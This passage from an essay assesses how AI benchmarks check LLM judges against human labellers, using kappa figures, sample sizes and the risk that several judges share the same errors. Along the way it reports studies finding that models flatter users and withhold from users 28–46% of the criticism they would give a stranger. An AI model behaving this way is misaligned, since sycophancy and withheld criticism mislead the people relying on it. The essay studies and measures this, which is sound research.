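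A second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, also had an average kappa of 0.67 across the study's four questions, but its kappa on the question about the fate of the claim was only 0.40.

The sample has about 23 replies per model, too few to show whether the judge works equally well on every model. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, so 23 of its replies would contain 0.2 abandoned claims on average, which leaves the judge's sensitivity for that model untested. Still, DeepSeek's older 7B model did so in 40% of replies, and a difference that large between the two models is unlikely to come from the judge alone.

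### Three judges that agree about flattery

*EUDAIMONIA* tests 26 models on nine requirements, including that a model shouldn't flatter users, claim to have feelings or try to prolong a conversation. The main judge is Claude Opus 4.6. The first check mixed the requirements, and some contributed few replies, so the researchers ran a second check with 20 replies for each.

In the second check, the judge's kappa was 0.08 below the human one, compared with 0.05 in the first, though both samples are too small to establish that the gap grew. The results for separate behaviours are more useful. The judge agreed with individual labellers 97.5% of the time on fabricated personal information but only 70% of the time on flattery, where the labellers agreed with each other 90% of the time.

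The judge contradicted both people on five of the 20 flattery replies, a figure that can be worked out from the published percentages. The two people who labelled the replies agreed on 18 and disagreed on two. Comparing the judge with each person on every reply gives 40 comparisons, of which 28 (70%) were matches. On each of the two disputed replies, the judge had to match exactly one person, which accounts for two matches. The other 26 must come from 13 replies on which it matched both people. That leaves five of the 18 replies on which the people agreed and the judge matched neither.

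Five out of 18 is 28%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 53%. This is good evidence that the judge has trouble identifying flattery, but the problem could be moderate or very large. The figures also don't show whether the judge flags too much or too little, so the benchmark's average flattery rate of 54% could be too high or too low.

The researchers also had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro label the same models' replies. On flattery, kappa was 0.68 to 0.82 between pairs of judges but only 0.33 to 0.44 between judges and people. The judges seem to share an idea of flattery that differs from the human one. An auditor who compared Claude only with the other two judges would have concluded that flattery was among the easiest requirements to judge. The comparison is inexact because the figures for pairs of judges cover all the replies, while those involving people cover only 20. Still, it is some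 of the clearest evidence in these studies that several judges can make the same mistakes.

The three judges produced very similar rankings of the models (the rank correlations were at least 0.96), yet their rates differed considerably.

| Audited model | Violations by Claude Opus 4.6's labels | By Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels | By GPT-5.4's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.6% | 16.2% | 18.9% |
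| GPT-6 Astra | 19.5% | 19.2% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.7% | 32.4% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4o | 40.2% | 35.5% | 44.3% |

Grok 4.7 comes first and GPT-6 Astra second whichever judge does the labelling. But Claude Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-4o is 9.5 points with Claude as the judge, 3.1 with Gemini and 0.9 with GPT-5.4. The rank correlation between judges can be nearly perfect despite these differences, because the order of the two models doesn't change.

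The researchers checked for favouritism and found that most of the apparent advantage for Anthropic's models isn't specific to them, since Claude is also relatively lenient towards other companies' models with low violation rates. When Claude's labels are compared with GPT-5.4's, about four points of the advantage remain unexplained for the Claude Opus models. The researchers had revised their rules until Claude's labels matched their own reading, which may explain why the other judges apply the same wording differently. They warn readers not to compare rates from different judges.

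### Criticism that a judge might miss

Li and colleagues measure sycophancy by comparing a model's two replies to the same Reddit post. The model first replies as if a stranger had written the post, then as if the user had. If it calls the stranger's behaviour wrong but doesn't say so to the user, they count the criticism as withheld. In posts about personal conflicts, the seven models withheld between 28% and 46% of their criticisms.

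GPT-4.1 labelled the replies, and three experts independently labelled 70 from each of the two datasets. On the personal conflicts, GPT-4.1's kappas with the individual experts averaged 0.71, the same as the average between pairs of experts. Its kappa with the experts' majority label was 0.78, higher than the 0.72 among the experts, but a majority label is easier to match than any one person's labels. On the other dataset, which contains unpopular opinions, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.76 with the individual experts, and the experts averaged 0.82 with each other.

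The majority labels may also reflect one person's view. In both datasets, the judge's kappa with the majority matches its kappa with the third expert to four decimal places, so the other two experts apparently never outvoted the third in 140 replies. The third expert may have been the most careful of the three, but even then the reference labels have less independent support than three people's opinions would suggest.

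A more serious possibility is that the judge misses polite criticism. Suppose a model criticises the user whenever it would criticise a stranger, but more gently, and the judge misses a quarter of these gentler criticisms. The study would then report that the model withheld 25% of its criticisms, close to the lowest figure it found. If half of the 70 replies on personal conflicts were addressed to the user, perhaps 20 of those 35 contained criticism. Even if the judge caught 19 of the 20, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would extend down to 75%, so the check couldn't rule out this explanation.

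It is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the highest figure is 46%. The labelling instructions also required people and the judge to separate a reply's tone from its position. But the same doubt affects the study's other main finding, that models withhold more criticism from users who say they are sad or lonely. Replies to those users contained more hedging, which could make criticism harder to recognise. Researchers could settle this by labelling a larger sample of replies to users in distress and measuring the judge's sensitivity on those alone.

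### Five experts and a better sample

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* has the most careful check of the four. GPT-5.4-mini scores whether a proposed equation respects scientific constraints and how much of a hidden equation it recovers. GPT-4.1 decides whether a model has reproduced a published formula from memory. Five scientifically trained people labelled 135 items for each score, in shuffled order, without seeing the judge's label or which model had produced the equation.

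Kappa between human and judge labels was 0.82 ± 0.05 for constraints, 0.77 ± 0.11 for memory and 0.84 ± 0.05 for recovery. The validation sample contains the same number of items from each of nine models and is spread across the judge's possible scores, so it covers rare scores as well as common ones. The researchers acknowledge that the kappas therefore describe this sample, not the benchmark's natural mix. They also publish the cross-tables of human and judge labels. The constraints kappa is based on 892 separate checks of 135 equations, and the bootstrap for its interval correctly resamples whole equations.

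The recovery score has five levels. The judge matched the experts' label exactly on only 67% of items, but was within one level on 98.5%. The 0.84 is a weighted kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance in levels, so near misses count for little. That suits a benchmark that reports an average score, but it would overstate the judge's reliability if the benchmark reported only how often models recovered the complete equation.

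With 15 items per model, the researchers could also have tested whether the judge favours certain models. On recovery, GPT-6 scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%, and the judge, like GPT-6, comes from OpenAI. Based on the published error sizes, an estimate of the difference in the judge's bias between two models would have a margin of error of about ±11 points, before any weighting. The test would be just precise enough to show whether favouritism could account for the whole 14-point lead, but not whether it accounts for half of it.

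### When the agreement figure is all there is

A classifier's kappa with people can be close to the kappa between people even when the rate it reports is badly distorted. *WildFeedback* (2024) used a GPT model to detect signs that users were satisfied or dissatisfied with a chatbot. For dissatisfaction, the model's kappa with people was 0.50, compared with 0.54 between people, but it caught only 48% of the cases that people had labelled as dissatisfied.

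The paper's accuracy, precision and sensitivity figures imply that people found dissatisfaction in about 30% of the texts and the model in about 17%. For satisfaction, both rates were about 16%, because the model's misses and false alarms were about equal in number. The model's kappa was within 0.04 of the human kappa on both questions, so the kappas alone give a reader no reason to trust the model's satisfaction rate more than its dissatisfaction rate.

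For a 2025 study of about 4.5 million Claude conversations, Anthropic's researchers ran two pilots on WildChat and revised their definitions and prompts until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time, according to the study's appendix. Piloting the codebook is good practice and resembles ANES's procedure. But 80% is a weak standard for an uncommon category, and the final figure overstates agreement unless it was measured on conversations that weren't used in the revisions.

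*Invisible Failures in Human–AI Interactions* (2026) labelled 100,000 WildChat transcripts with Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers developed and validated the labelling guidelines by having Claude and GPT-5.4 refine them repeatedly under human oversight, and they report high kappas. This process probably made the guidelines clearer, but two models that have refined the same guidelines no longer provide an independent test of them. The flattery results in *EUDAIMONIA* show how much judges' agreement can differ from people's. A human check like the one in *SciIntBench* would be much stronger evidence.

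### How the checks compare with the ANES procedure

Several of these studies do well on ANES's first requirement, to explain why the categories measure what they are supposed to. Alnasser and colleagues take their categories from research on how people disagree in conversation. Li and colleagues start from a psychological theory of ingratiation. Psychologists and online-safety specialists helped develop the rules behind *EUDAIMONIA*.

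They also follow the survey standard by giving people and the judge the same written rules, which makes it easier to tell whether an error comes from the rules or the judge. Alnasser and colleagues' second expert worked without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's, and the researchers published the agreement from that single round. *EUDAIMONIA* reports each labeller's agreement with the judge separately. These kappas range from 0.43 to 0.86, which the pooled kappa of 0.71 alone would not show.

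ANES also wants researchers to publish the texts. This creates a problem for AI benchmarks that surveys don't have, because a developer can train a model on published test questions. *EUDAIMONIA* therefore releases its opening questions but withholds 229 longer conversations. Outsiders can inspect the rules and many of the questions, and the researchers keep a test that developers haven't seen.

The largest shortcoming is that the four studies of model outputs use their human labels to establish that the judge is good enough, then report rates or scores from the judge's labels without correcting them. None of the checks in the table reports the judge's agreement with people separately for each audited model, although comparing models is a main purpose of all four studies. Most of the samples are too small to give precise results for each model, but even rough results could reveal that a judge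 fails badly on one model.

Publishing the human and judge labels for every item in the validation sample would let readers do some of this themselves. Readers can work out the judge's five contradictions on flattery from *EUDAIMONIA*'s percentages only because each reply had two human labellers and two possible labels. With a third labeller or a third category, the same percentages would fit many patterns of error.
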